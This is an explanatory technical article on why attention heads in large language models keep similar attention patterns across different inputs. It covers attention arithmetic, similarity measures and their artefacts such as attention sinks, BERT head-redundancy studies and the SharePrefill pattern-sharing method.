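# Why the same attention heads in large language models resemble each other across different inputs

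## What does it mean for two attention heads to behave alike, and why is stable likeness a puzzle?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most such models are transformers, in which many small units called attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han et al., 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model with 1,024 heads. A model with 70 billion parameters has thousands (Singh, 2026, *Not All Attention Is Equal*). What a head attends to changes with the text, but the pattern of which heads resemble each other changes much less. *Accelerating Prefilling for Long-Context LLMs via Sparse Pattern Sharing* (Peng, Fu et al., 2025) uses this regularity to speed up inference and calls its explanation an open question.

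### Tokens, layers and heads

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The splits can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). At first this vector reflects only the token and perhaps its position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the token's residual stream.

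Within a layer, attention is the only part that brings in information from other tokens, while the feedforward network works on each token separately. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) shows why a model needs that information. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" means the road. A vector based on the word "it" alone would be the same in both sentences, so it couldn't represent the difference in meaning.

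An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head can be treated as adding its own output to the residual stream independently. This is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which the layer joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Because the heads contribute independently, it makes sense to study one head, or a pair of them, in isolation.

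### One head, worked through with numbers

Stack the tokens' residual-stream vectors into a matrix $X$, one row per token. Three learned matrices turn each row into a query, a key and a value: $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$, $V = XW_V$. The head then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\mathrm{mask}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. A token's query represents it as the one doing the reading, its key represents it as a candidate to read from, and its value is what a reader receives.

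This example uses the sentence "Aunt Sally loves tea", with one token per word, and a head with $d = 4$. The numbers are invented, and the weights are rounded.

| Token | Query | Key | Weight on "Aunt" | on "Sally" | on "loves" | on "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sally | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| loves | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0 |
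| tea | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

To compute the last row, we multiply the query of "tea" by each key, coordinate by coordinate, and add the products, which gives 2, 4, 0 and 0. We then divide by $\sqrt{4} = 2$, which keeps the scores from growing too large for stable training, to get the attention logits 1, 2, 0 and 0. The softmax raises $e$ to each logit (2.72, 7.39, 1 and 1) and divides each result by the total, 12.11. The resulting weights sum to 1, with most of the weight on "Sally".

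The causal mask causes the zeros in the upper right. A model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token, so the mask sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The query of "Aunt" would match the key of "Sally" quite well, but "Sally" comes later, so "Aunt" can attend only to itself, with weight 1.

These sixteen weights are the head's attention pattern on this sentence. The last step is to multiply them by $V$. Suppose one coordinate of the value vectors is 10 for "Sally" and 0 for the other tokens. In that coordinate, the head's result at "tea" is 0.61 × 10, or 6.1.

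### Where a head looks and what it passes on

Now change the value of "Sally" from 10 to −10. The result at "tea" becomes −6.1, and the attention pattern stays exactly as it was. Elhage and colleagues made this separation the basis of their framework. The query and key matrices act only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, which determines where the head attends. The value matrix and the output matrix $W_O$, which writes the result back into the residual stream, act only through $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, which determines what the head moves. In the form that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses, a head adds to token $i$ the sum

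$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

with the weights $a_{ij}$ depending on $W_{QK}$ alone, for given inputs. Elhage and colleagues suggest picturing two runs of the model, the first to record every attention pattern and the second with those patterns frozen in place. Everything the value-output weights do, they do in the second run.

Two heads can have identical attention patterns and write opposite things, so "alike" here means alike in attention pattern, that is, in which tokens the heads attend to. One reason for this choice is that a pattern can be plotted directly, whereas value vectors, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) stresses, have coordinates that need not correspond to anything a person could name. Li and colleagues instead correlated the size of each head's output from token to token between heads. Their results bear on the question only indirectly, since the size of an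 output also depends on the value-output weights.

### Position, sinks and shared keys

Apart from the mask, the formula so far does not account for word order. Most current models add this information through rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, quickly for some pairs and slowly for others. In the dot product of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance $i - j$. The logit therefore depends on the contents of the two tokens and the distance between them, so it stays the same if both tokens move fifty places down the text with their contents unchanged.

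A second regularity comes from the softmax. It makes each row of weights sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. In trained models, much of this weight goes to the first token, whatever it is, and a token that attracts weight this way is called an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the first token's share at 20 to 50 per cent in some cases. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the first token's role to the causal mask, which lets every later token read from the first one but not the reverse. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that sinks persist even in text made of random tokens. Sinks can also occur elsewhere in the text, and heads differ in how much they use them. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak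 one in the first head of layer 1. The purpose of sinks is less settled. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, which limits how much information mixes between tokens, and newer work arguing that the sink holds information about the whole input.

Some heads are alike partly by design. In grouped-query attention, which *PeekKV* (2026) describes as standard in most open-weight models, several heads share one set of keys and values but have different queries. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each group of four heads shares a set. Li and colleagues found that the outputs of heads in the same group are more strongly correlated than those of other heads in the same layer, with an average correlation strength of 0.360 against 0.176. Sharing keys and values does not guarantee this result, because each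 head still has its own queries and output matrix.

Some recent models also contain layers with no attention pattern, meaning they produce no softmax row over earlier tokens. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which compares 59 model releases, describes a growing use of hybrids, in which some layers instead keep a running summary of the preceding text in a fixed size. In these hybrids, the question of similar patterns arises only for the softmax layers.

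### The puzzle

Let $A_h(x)$ be the pattern of head $h$ on a text $x$, and let $S_{gh}(x)$ be a number that measures how alike the patterns of heads $g$ and $h$ are on that text. The similarity matrix is the table of $S_{gh}(x)$ for all pairs of heads. For 1,024 heads, it covers 523,776 distinct pairs.

Stable similarity is the finding that $S(x)$ and $S(x')$ are nearly equal for two different texts, even where $A_h(x)$ and $A_h(x')$ are not. Suppose two heads both put nine tenths of their weight on the second token of one text, and both put nine tenths on the fifth token of another. Each pattern has changed completely and the relation between them has not changed at all. (If the texts differ in length, the two patterns of one head are not even the same size, so there is no entry-by-entry way to compare them. The two similarity matrices always match in size.)

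The model's weights are the same for every text, but they fix only the rule each head uses to turn a text into a pattern. Two different rules can produce similar patterns on one text and different patterns on the next, so fixed weights alone don't explain why the same heads resemble each other across texts.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". They broke the attention logits down into contributions from features, which are directions in the residual stream that tend to have a recognisable meaning. The heads that retrieved "Sally" combined two heuristics that both apply to that token, attending to any name and attending to the names of aunts and uncles.

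Suppose we split them between two heads. Head A gives a logit of 3 to any name, head B gives a logit of 3 to the name of an aunt or uncle, and both give 0 to everything else. As a rough measure of similarity, we add up the smaller of the two heads' attention weights on each token, so that 1 means identical rows and 0 means no overlap. We compare the heads' attention from the last token of each sentence.

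- In "Aunt Sally loves tea", both heads put 0.87 on "Sally" and 0.04 on each of the other tokens. Their similarity is 1.
- In "Tom loves green tea", head A puts 0.87 on "Tom". Head B finds no match and spreads its weight evenly, 0.25 on each token. Their similarity is 0.38.

No weight in either head has changed. A researcher who tested the pair only on stories about aunts would call them duplicates.

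Something similar happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and whether it is red. With "yellow", one set of heads ("concordance heads") attended from the colour back to "banana"; with "red", another set ("discordance heads") did. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side, attention moved from the first set to the second and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No", without any change to the weights. A head that linked any colour word to the noun before it would therefore resemble the concordance heads on one question and the discordance heads on the other. Kamath and colleagues do not expect heads to keep a single role over a broader range of text.

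The arithmetic behind these cases is simple. Leave aside position and some correction terms, and the logit that head $h$ gives to the pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sum_{f,g} u_f(i)\, u_g(j)\, c^h_{fg}$$

where $u_f(i)$ is how strongly feature $f$ is present at token $i$, and $c^h_{fg}$ is a coefficient that the head's query-key weights determine. The coefficients are fixed. The features come from the text, by way of the earlier layers. If two heads have different coefficients, their similarity can stay constant only if the differences rarely matter on the texts that people actually test. So either the coefficients are more alike than one would expect of separately learned heads, or the features vary less freely, or content hardly enters into the pattern, or the measured similarity is misleading to begin with. That leaves four candidate explanations, each with its own prediction:

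- Artefacts of measurement. In the table for "Aunt Sally loves tea", seven of the sixteen weights would be the same for any head whatsoever: the six zeros from the mask and the 1 in the first row. A measure that counts them will find agreement everywhere. Heads in one layer also read the same residual stream, which Li and colleagues treat as the main source of false correlation in their own data. If artefacts are the explanation, the similarity should shrink once a measure corrects for them.
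- Heads that attend by position or to a sink. Two heads that both look one token back will agree on every text, and so will two heads that both rest on the first token. In "Tom loves green tea", a head B that used the first token as a sink would land on "Tom" and match head A for a reason that has nothing to do with names. This kind of similarity should survive on random tokens. It has a limitation, though, because heads of this sort keep much the same pattern from text to text, and the puzzle is sharpest for heads that do not.
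- Shared query-key structure. Two heads in the same layer with the same $W_{QK}$ and the same treatment of position must produce identical patterns on any input, and heads with similar matrices may come close. For heads in different layers the guarantee lapses, since the residual stream changes on the way up. Similarity of this origin should leave a trace in the weights and should hold on strange text as well as on ordinary text.
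- Features that occur together in ordinary text. Heads A and B have different rules, but if nearly every name in the test texts belonged to an aunt, nobody would notice. Here the similarity should be high on ordinary text and break down on text that pulls the features apart.

Different pairs of heads may well have different explanations. Shared query-key structure and co-occurring features are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict the same stable matrix on ordinary text. Distinguishing them requires either examining the weights or using a text that is as unusual for heads A and B as one about Tom.

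## How is similarity between heads measured, and how much of it is an artefact?

The comparison of heads A and B used a rough overlap score. Researchers use several other measures, and their results can differ widely. In the example below, the same two heads score 0.99 on one measure and 0.33 on another. Measurement artefacts are worth addressing before the other three explanations because testing those requires a meaningful score.

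### Measures for one pair of heads

Let $p$ and $q$ be the rows of weights that two heads produce for the same reading token. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, use the overlap score in the form

$$S(p,q) = 1 - \tfrac12\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

and average it over all rows of the pattern. (Adding up the smaller of the two weights on each token gives the same number.) A score of 0.9 means that one head would have to move a tenth of its weight to match the other.

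Cosine similarity multiplies the weights together, so the largest ones dominate:

$$\cos(p,q)=\frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$$

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, flatten each whole attention pattern into one vector before computing cosine similarity. This gives extra influence to rows in which a single token takes most of the attention weight.

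The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each row with the average of the two, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{m_j}}$$

With logarithms to base 2, this distance runs from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no token in common. It is sensitive to ratios, so a token that gets 0.02 of one head's attention and 0.10 of the other's adds about eight times as much to the sum under the root as a token that gets 0.42 and 0.50. The overlap score treats these two gaps as equal. Peng and colleagues use the distance as a safety check before one head reuses another's sparse pattern. Their method compares the two heads' attention from the last block of tokens and allows the reuse only if the distance is below 0.2.

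For the similarity matrix itself they use Jaccard overlap. If $P$ and $Q$ are the sparse patterns of two heads, the score is

$$J(P,Q)=\frac{|P\cap Q|}{|P\cup Q|}$$

Jaccard overlap measures how much two heads select the same places and ignores how much weight each place gets. Peng and colleagues chose it because it doesn't count places that both heads skip. Suppose two heads each keep 5 blocks out of 100, with none in common. They agree on the 90 blocks that neither keeps, but their Jaccard overlap is 0.

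The measures so far are symmetric, but *ProxyAttn* (2025) uses one that is not. It takes the 1,024 tokens to which one head attends most and adds up the weight that another head gives them. The score can be high when the tokens come from a head with broad attention and the weights from a head with narrow attention, but low when the two heads are swapped.

Distance correlation compares two heads' whole attention patterns. It computes the distance between every two rows of each head's pattern, centres both tables of distances so that their rows and columns average zero, and correlates the tables. The result is high when the two heads change their attention from one reading token to the next in a related way, even if they attend to different tokens. For example, if one head always attends one token back and another always attends two back, their cosine similarity on a long text is close to 0,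 but their distance correlation is close to 1 because nearly all the rows in each pattern are equally far apart. Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Attention Redundancy*, include distance correlation among seven measures they apply to BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

### The same two heads with and without a sink

Suppose two heads give the last token of a five-token text the weights [0.80, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10] and [0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02]. Both heads use the first token as a sink, but they rank the other four in opposite order. If we drop the first token and rescale the rest to sum to 1, the weights become [0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50] and [0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10].

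| Measure | All five tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Share of one head's weight on the other's top two tokens | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top two tokens | 0.33 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap of the fewest tokens that hold 90% of the weight | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The cosine of 0.99 comes almost entirely from the sink: the first token contributes 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the numerator's 0.647. Jaccard overlap is more robust because it counts the sink as one token, however much attention it receives, but in the last line removing the sink raises the score instead of lowering it. Without the sink, each head needs three tokens instead of two to reach 90 per cent, and two sets of three drawn from four tokens must share at least two. A Jaccard score is therefore hard to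 interpret without knowing how many tokens each head keeps. The base of the logarithm can also matter. With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance on all five tokens is 0.18, which would fall below a threshold of 0.2 instead of above it.

Which column is the right one depends on the question, but there is a good argument for the second. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) starts from the observation that the sink's value vector is usually close to zero. Write $a_0$ for the weight on the sink and $v_j$ for the value vectors. The head's result is then approximately

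$$(1-a_0)\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{a_j}{1-a_0}\,v_j$$

The rescaled weights determine the mixture of tokens, and $1-a_0$ scales that mixture. Both heads have $1-a_0 = 0.2$, but their mixtures are very different.

### From one pair to a stable matrix

Stability needs a second measurement on top of the first. A researcher runs the model on two sets of texts, $X$ and $X'$, averages the similarity of each pair of heads within each set, and correlates the two lists of averages:

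$$r=\mathrm{corr}_{g<h}\big(\bar S_{gh}(X),\,\bar S_{gh}(X')\big)$$

A value near 1 means that pairs scoring high on one set also score high on the other. The correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so if every score were half as large on the second set as on the first, $r$ would still be 1. It therefore helps to report the average difference between the two matrices as well.

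With 1,024 heads, $r$ is computed over 523,776 pairs, but these pairs are not independent. Each head belongs to 1,023 of them, so if one head starts to attend mainly to the first token in the second set of texts, up to 1,023 entries change together. The usual significance formulas assume independent entries and would greatly overstate the significance of $r$. A standard remedy is the Mantel test, which shuffles the head labels in one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and recomputes $r$ many times. If the real $r$ is higher than almost all the shuffled ones, the match between particular heads is unlikely to be due to chance.

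An $r$ higher than nearly every shuffle produces can result from layer membership alone. Imagine a model in which, on any text, every two heads in the same layer score 0.6 and every other pair scores 0.3. Then $r$ is exactly 1 and higher than in nearly every shuffle, even though no head resembles any particular head in its layer more than the others. Shuffling heads only within their own layers tests the more interesting claim that particular heads resemble each other beyond what their layers explain.

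Averaging over texts can also make similarity look stable when it varies from text to text. Heads A and B had a similarity of 1 on the sentence about Aunt Sally and 0.38 on the one about Tom. Their average is 0.94 in any test set with 90% sentences of the first kind and 10% of the second. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found nearly the same averages with 10,000 texts as with a million. This shows that they had enough data to estimate the average, but it doesn't show how much single texts vary around it.

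### What else raises the score

The sink effect in the invented example also appears in a real model. In *Learn from the Past*, Yao and Wang (2025) sorted attention patterns in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the share of weight on the sink and computed the cosine similarity between the groups. The similarities shifted markedly once the sink held more than 90 per cent of the weight.

Sinks can also hide the few rows in which a head is active. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that seems to become active only when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. Suppose another head did the same for commas. In a text of 100 tokens with two apostrophes and three commas, the two heads would agree on 95 rows and differ on the five where one of them is active.

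Some overlap comes from position more generally. *MInference 1.0* (2024) reports that in an attention pattern of Llama-3-8B on a text of 128,000 tokens, the 4,096 most-attended tokens, about 3 per cent of the text, received 96.8 per cent of the attention. The same positions in a different text received 83.7 per cent. The paper reasonably treats the drop as evidence that attention depends on context, but most of the attention still went to the same positions when the text changed.

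Blocks that heads keep regardless of content can also inflate Jaccard overlap. Suppose each head keeps four blocks per row of blocks, consisting of the first, the two most recent, and one selected by content. Two heads that never agree on the content block still share three of five distinct blocks, which gives a score of 0.6. Peng and colleagues found many scores above 0.5 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct-262k. Some of the heads they plot share irregular, staircase-like patterns that a first block and a local window would not produce, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether overlap comes from such patterns or from the first block and local window.

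The causal mask inflates similarity scores mainly on short texts, because early tokens have few places to attend to and make up a larger share of the text. If two heads each put all their weight on one permitted token at random, they agree on 46 per cent of rows in a text of 5 tokens and on 9 per cent in a text of 50. Bali and colleagues trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting weights and looked for each head's counterpart in the other copies. Their similarity scores fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. Some of the fall may be due to the mask inflating scores less as prompts get longer.

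Near-zero attention weights can raise the Pearson correlation between two heads, one of the measures in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020), without changing their cosine similarity. If one head splits its weight equally between the first and second of four tokens, and another between the first and third, their correlation is 0 and their cosine similarity is 0.50. Adding 96 tokens that both heads ignore raises the correlation to 0.49 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.50.

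Searching for the best match also raises similarity scores. If unrelated heads had normally distributed similarities with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 12 independent candidates would score about 0.46 on average, and the best of 144 about 0.56. Bali and colleagues' scores rose slightly when a head could match any layer of the other copy instead of only the same layer, which they attributed to the larger pool of candidates. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues compare whole layers of a 12-head BERT, they show only the best pair out of 144. Their results for individual heads are more informative. In a 24-layer BERT with 16 heads per layer, they matched each head to its closest counterpart in the previous layer. The best-matched head scored around 0.8, the fifth from the bottom around 0.6, and the worst below 0.5. They averaged over texts before choosing the match, so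 each head had the same match for every text. Choosing a new match for each text would have raised the scores further.

In models with grouped-query attention, a search of this kind is likely to find heads that share keys by design. *VSPrefill* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, patterns are highly consistent within a key-value group and differ strongly between groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 0.3 per cent of head pairs are in the same group, so they barely affect an average over all pairs. But every head has three partners in its group, and a best-match score could largely reflect its similarity to them.

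### What the random-head baseline rules out

If the design of the transformer made heads alike, heads with random weights should be alike too. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a lemma against this. Take two heads whose query and key matrices have independent random entries with mean zero, and give both heads the same input. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are their tables of attention logits, then for every pair of tokens

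$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L_1-L_2)_{ij}^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L_1)_{ij}^2\big]$$

The proof expands the squared difference between the two heads' logits into each head's squared logit and a cross term. The squared logits have the same expected size, and the cross term vanishes in expectation because the heads are independent and their logits average zero. The logits are therefore as far apart as any two uncorrelated quantities of that size, so reading the same residual stream does not by itself make two heads' logits agree.

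But the lemma only covers values before the softmax, and all the similarity measures above are applied after it. Suppose two random heads give five tokens the logits (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0). The logits have a correlation of −0.75, but the softmax turns both sets into weights of about 0.2 each, and the resulting rows have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Small logits like these are typical of untrained models. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) proves that under a common way of setting the initial weights, attention becomes uniform as the length of the query and key vectors goes to infinity. So untrained heads can look almost identical simply because each one spreads its attention almost evenly across the tokens.

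Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained one six-layer BERT on Wikipedia and another on random data, then measured both models on both kinds of text. The Wikipedia model had higher similarity between layers on both, and the training data mattered more than the test data. They conclude that the redundancy comes from training on language. This is good evidence that the architecture and training procedure alone are not enough to produce similarity at that level. However, both models were trained, so the experiment does not supply the missing untrained baseline. The similarity could also still be partly an artefact, since training on language may be what teaches heads to use sinks and fixed offsets. Both the lemma and the experiment concern how high the scores are, not how stable they are, and a matrix of low scores can be perfectly stable.

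### Controls for a sound test

A convincing test of stable similarity needs at least four controls.

- Sink removal. The sink score in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), which is the average weight a token receives from all tokens in the text, shows which columns to drop. The remaining weights in each row then need rescaling. This has to happen row by row, because Yao and Wang found a head whose sink weight swings between high and low while the model writes a single text. Where the sink holds 0.99, rescaling multiplies the rest by 100, noise included, so such rows should count for less. Deleting the first token from the text itself is a different intervention: in Gemma 7B, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* found that removing the special start token made the attention patterns much smoother.
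- Shuffled heads. The correlation between the two similarity matrices should beat the same correlation with the heads shuffled within each layer. In models with grouped-query attention, pairs that share keys need separate treatment, or they may account for the whole difference.
- An untrained model. The comparison should use patterns after the softmax, and it should cover stability as well as the level of similarity. Random weights are still fixed weights, so some random heads will be closer than others by luck and may stay closer on every text. Wu and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously. They compared the token vectors (not the attention) of untrained models, and found that models from the same family resembled each other more than models from different families.
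- Random tokens. Similarity that survives on meaningless sequences can't come from features that occur together in ordinary text. A drop in similarity is harder to read. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some square-shaped structures in attention patterns disappear on noisy inputs. Heads that are alike because they both produce such structures may have nothing left to compare.

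## Does the similarity between heads stay the same when the input changes?

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) made an early map of similar heads. They ran BERT's base version, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. For each pair of the 144 heads, they added up the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance defined earlier) over every token in the data. They then plotted the heads as points on a plane, with heads that had similar attention close together. The points formed several clear clusters, and heads in the same layer were often neighbours. Many clusters matched behaviours the researchers had already described, such as attending to the next token and attending broadly across the whole text.

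The map pools all 1,000 passages into one number per pair of heads, so it can't show whether two heads that are close on one passage are also close on another.

### One similarity matrix for eight tasks

Bian and colleagues tested this directly, again on BERT-base, using eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. Some tasks involve classifying a single sentence, for example as grammatical or not, while others involve comparing two sentences or deciding whether one follows from the other. For each task, they ran up to 1,000 examples through the model and averaged the results into a 144 by 144 matrix of distances between heads.

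They repeated this with seven measures, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Four compare the two heads' attention one reading token at a time: cosine similarity, Pearson correlation, the Jensen-Shannon distance and the Bhattacharyya coefficient (a measure of how much two distributions overlap). The other three compare whole attention patterns: distance correlation, the Procrustes coefficient and canonical correlation. The last two rotate or recombine one pattern to fit the other.

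Under the token-by-token measures, the matrix has visible blocks, with the first four layers forming one cluster, the middle six another and the last two a third. To test stability, Bian and colleagues correlated the matrices from every two tasks for each measure. The correlations were high throughout, and somewhat higher between tasks of the same kind. The matrix from 1,000 sequences of randomly chosen tokens also correlated highly with those from the real tasks. They show these correlations as colours in a grid, without exact figures to compare with later work.

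They also compared the matrices before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a single task. On CoLA, the grammaticality task, the entries changed by 0.035 on average. This is a different sort of stability, because fine-tuning changes the weights while the texts stay the same. Still, it suggests that a little more training doesn't rearrange the relations between heads.

If random tokens are enough to identify similar heads, they can also be used to choose which heads to remove without any task data. Bian and colleagues clustered the heads using the random-token matrix, kept one head from each cluster, removed the rest and fine-tuned the pruned model. On four tasks, they could remove 85 per cent of the heads, leaving 22 of 144, and lose less than 5 per cent of performance. On two others, they could remove 75 per cent.

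Results were worse on the last two tasks, CoLA and STS-B. Bian and colleagues suggest that small validation sets made these results fluctuate. This explanation is not very convincing, since two of the tasks that went well, RTE and MRPC, have even smaller validation sets.

The pruning results are weaker evidence for stable groups than they look. Bian and colleagues did not compare their choice of heads with a random choice of the same number, and fine-tuning may let the remaining heads take over the work of the removed ones. A model might still perform these tasks after losing 85 per cent of its heads because the tasks require few heads, whether or not the removed heads closely resembled any that remained.

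### Separators, positions and layers

Bian and colleagues suspect that the stability comes from BERT's input format. Every input starts with a special token and ends with a separator token, and inputs with two sentences have another separator between them. If many heads attend mostly to these tokens, those heads will look alike on any task.

Measurements by Clark and colleagues make this plausible. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention goes to separators. A separator typically appears twice in a passage of 128 tokens, so even attention would give each occurrence less than 1 per cent. If a text has one separator and two heads each put 0.6 of their attention on it, their overlap score is at least 0.6, however the rest is distributed.

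Clark and colleagues also found that some heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most non-nouns attend to the separator. On random tokens, which have no grammar, a head like this would presumably attend to the separator most of the time. Two heads could then be alike on ordinary text because they track the same grammatical relation, and alike on random tokens because both attend to the separator. The matrix would show the same high score in both cases.

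Attention based on position would also help keep the similarity between heads stable when the input changes. Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half their attention on the previous token and five that did the same for the next token. Random tokens still have a previous and a next token, so these heads should attend to the same positions.

Layer membership alone can also make a matrix look stable, as the earlier example with scores of 0.6 and 0.3 showed. Some of the correlation that Bian and colleagues found must come from this, given the blocks in their results. They did not shuffle heads within layers, so we don't know how much of the correlation is specific to particular pairs of heads.

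Still, if heads in BERT looked alike mainly because their features occur together in ordinary text, random tokens should have broken up the matrix, and they did not. It is less clear whether this holds for newer models. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* ran a noise test on the StarCoder2 family of code models (3 to 15 billion parameters) and found few recognisable structures left in the attention patterns. This does not contradict Bian and colleagues, because the study did not compare pairs of heads, and heads can lose their structure and remain alike. But a stable matrix on random tokens may therefore describe heads that are doing very little.

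### Heads that change shape together

It is more puzzling when heads stay similar to each other even though their own attention patterns change with the input. Peng and colleagues looked for this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct-262k, a version of Llama 3 that accepts about 262,000 tokens. They used InfiniteBench, a set of tests that average 214,000 tokens and include dialogues, novels, computer code and mathematics.

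Peng and colleagues' main example has three heads: head 4 in layer 18, head 2 in layer 22 and head 7 in layer 25. On a dialogue task, all three produce a staircase-like pattern. On a task about finding bugs in code, they produce a different, irregular pattern but still resemble each other. They also plot matrices of Jaccard overlap for several tasks. The matrices have many scores above 0.5 and look much the same from task to task.

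The evidence from the three heads avoids several problems with the BERT evidence. The heads are in different layers, with separate keys, and read the residual stream at different stages, so their similarity can't come from sharing a layer. Their shape also changes with the text, so a fixed preference for certain positions is not enough to explain the similarity.

Peng and colleagues chose three of the model's 1,024 heads to illustrate the effect, which limits what we can conclude from them. For the rest of the model, the evidence for consistency is visual. They give no correlation coefficient between the matrices and no comparison with shuffled heads. They also write that the explanation for "the highly consistent similarity relationships among heads across different inputs remains unclear".

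### Testing the groups by sharing patterns

Peng and colleagues then built a method, SharePrefill, that relies on the groups staying together. Prefilling is the stage at which a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. On long prompts it is slow, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. If one head's sparse pattern also suits others, the model can compute full attention for that head and skip most of the work for the others. The method has four steps:

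1. Before the model is in use, the researchers run it on a single example from one InfiniteBench task, in which the model retrieves a value that belongs to a given key. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduces each head's attention map to 64 numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups heads whose numbers are close. Groups with fewer than five heads count as noise.
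2. On a new prompt, the first head in a group computes full attention. The method finds the smallest set of blocks that holds 90 per cent of that attention and stores it as the group's sparse pattern.
3. Each later head in the group reuses the stored pattern if it passes the Jensen-Shannon check described earlier, which compares its attention from the last block of tokens with the first head's.
4. Otherwise the head falls back on a vertical-slash pattern, which consists of some individual tokens that many later tokens attend to (vertical lines in the pattern) and some fixed distances back from each token (diagonals). Heads in noise groups get this pattern too, and so do highly sparse heads, meaning those whose attention from the last block is at least 0.3 away from an even spread.

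Only the grouping of heads comes from the retrieval example, while the patterns are new for every prompt. Sharing patterns within these groups would not work on dialogue or code if the groups did not carry over to those inputs at all.

Averaged over ten InfiniteBench tasks, SharePrefill scores slightly higher than full attention on both models. The Llama model scores 39.05 with SharePrefill and 38.16 with full attention, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 31.79 with SharePrefill and 31.56 with full attention. MInference, the earlier method that assigns each head a type of pattern in advance, scores 39.14 on Llama but only 29.23 on Qwen.

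These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing, because most heads in SharePrefill use the vertical-slash pattern anyway. Peng and colleagues tested that effect by running the Llama model with sharing switched off.

| Setting | Average score | Time for a 128,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 38.70 | 17.01 s |
| Sharing, except for highly sparse heads | 39.05 | 16.92 s |
| Sharing, including highly sparse heads | 39.35 | 20.02 s |

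(The row without sharing lists a score of 22.00 on a task of finding a passkey in a long text. This must be a misprint for 100.00, because the average of 38.70 is only correct with 100.)

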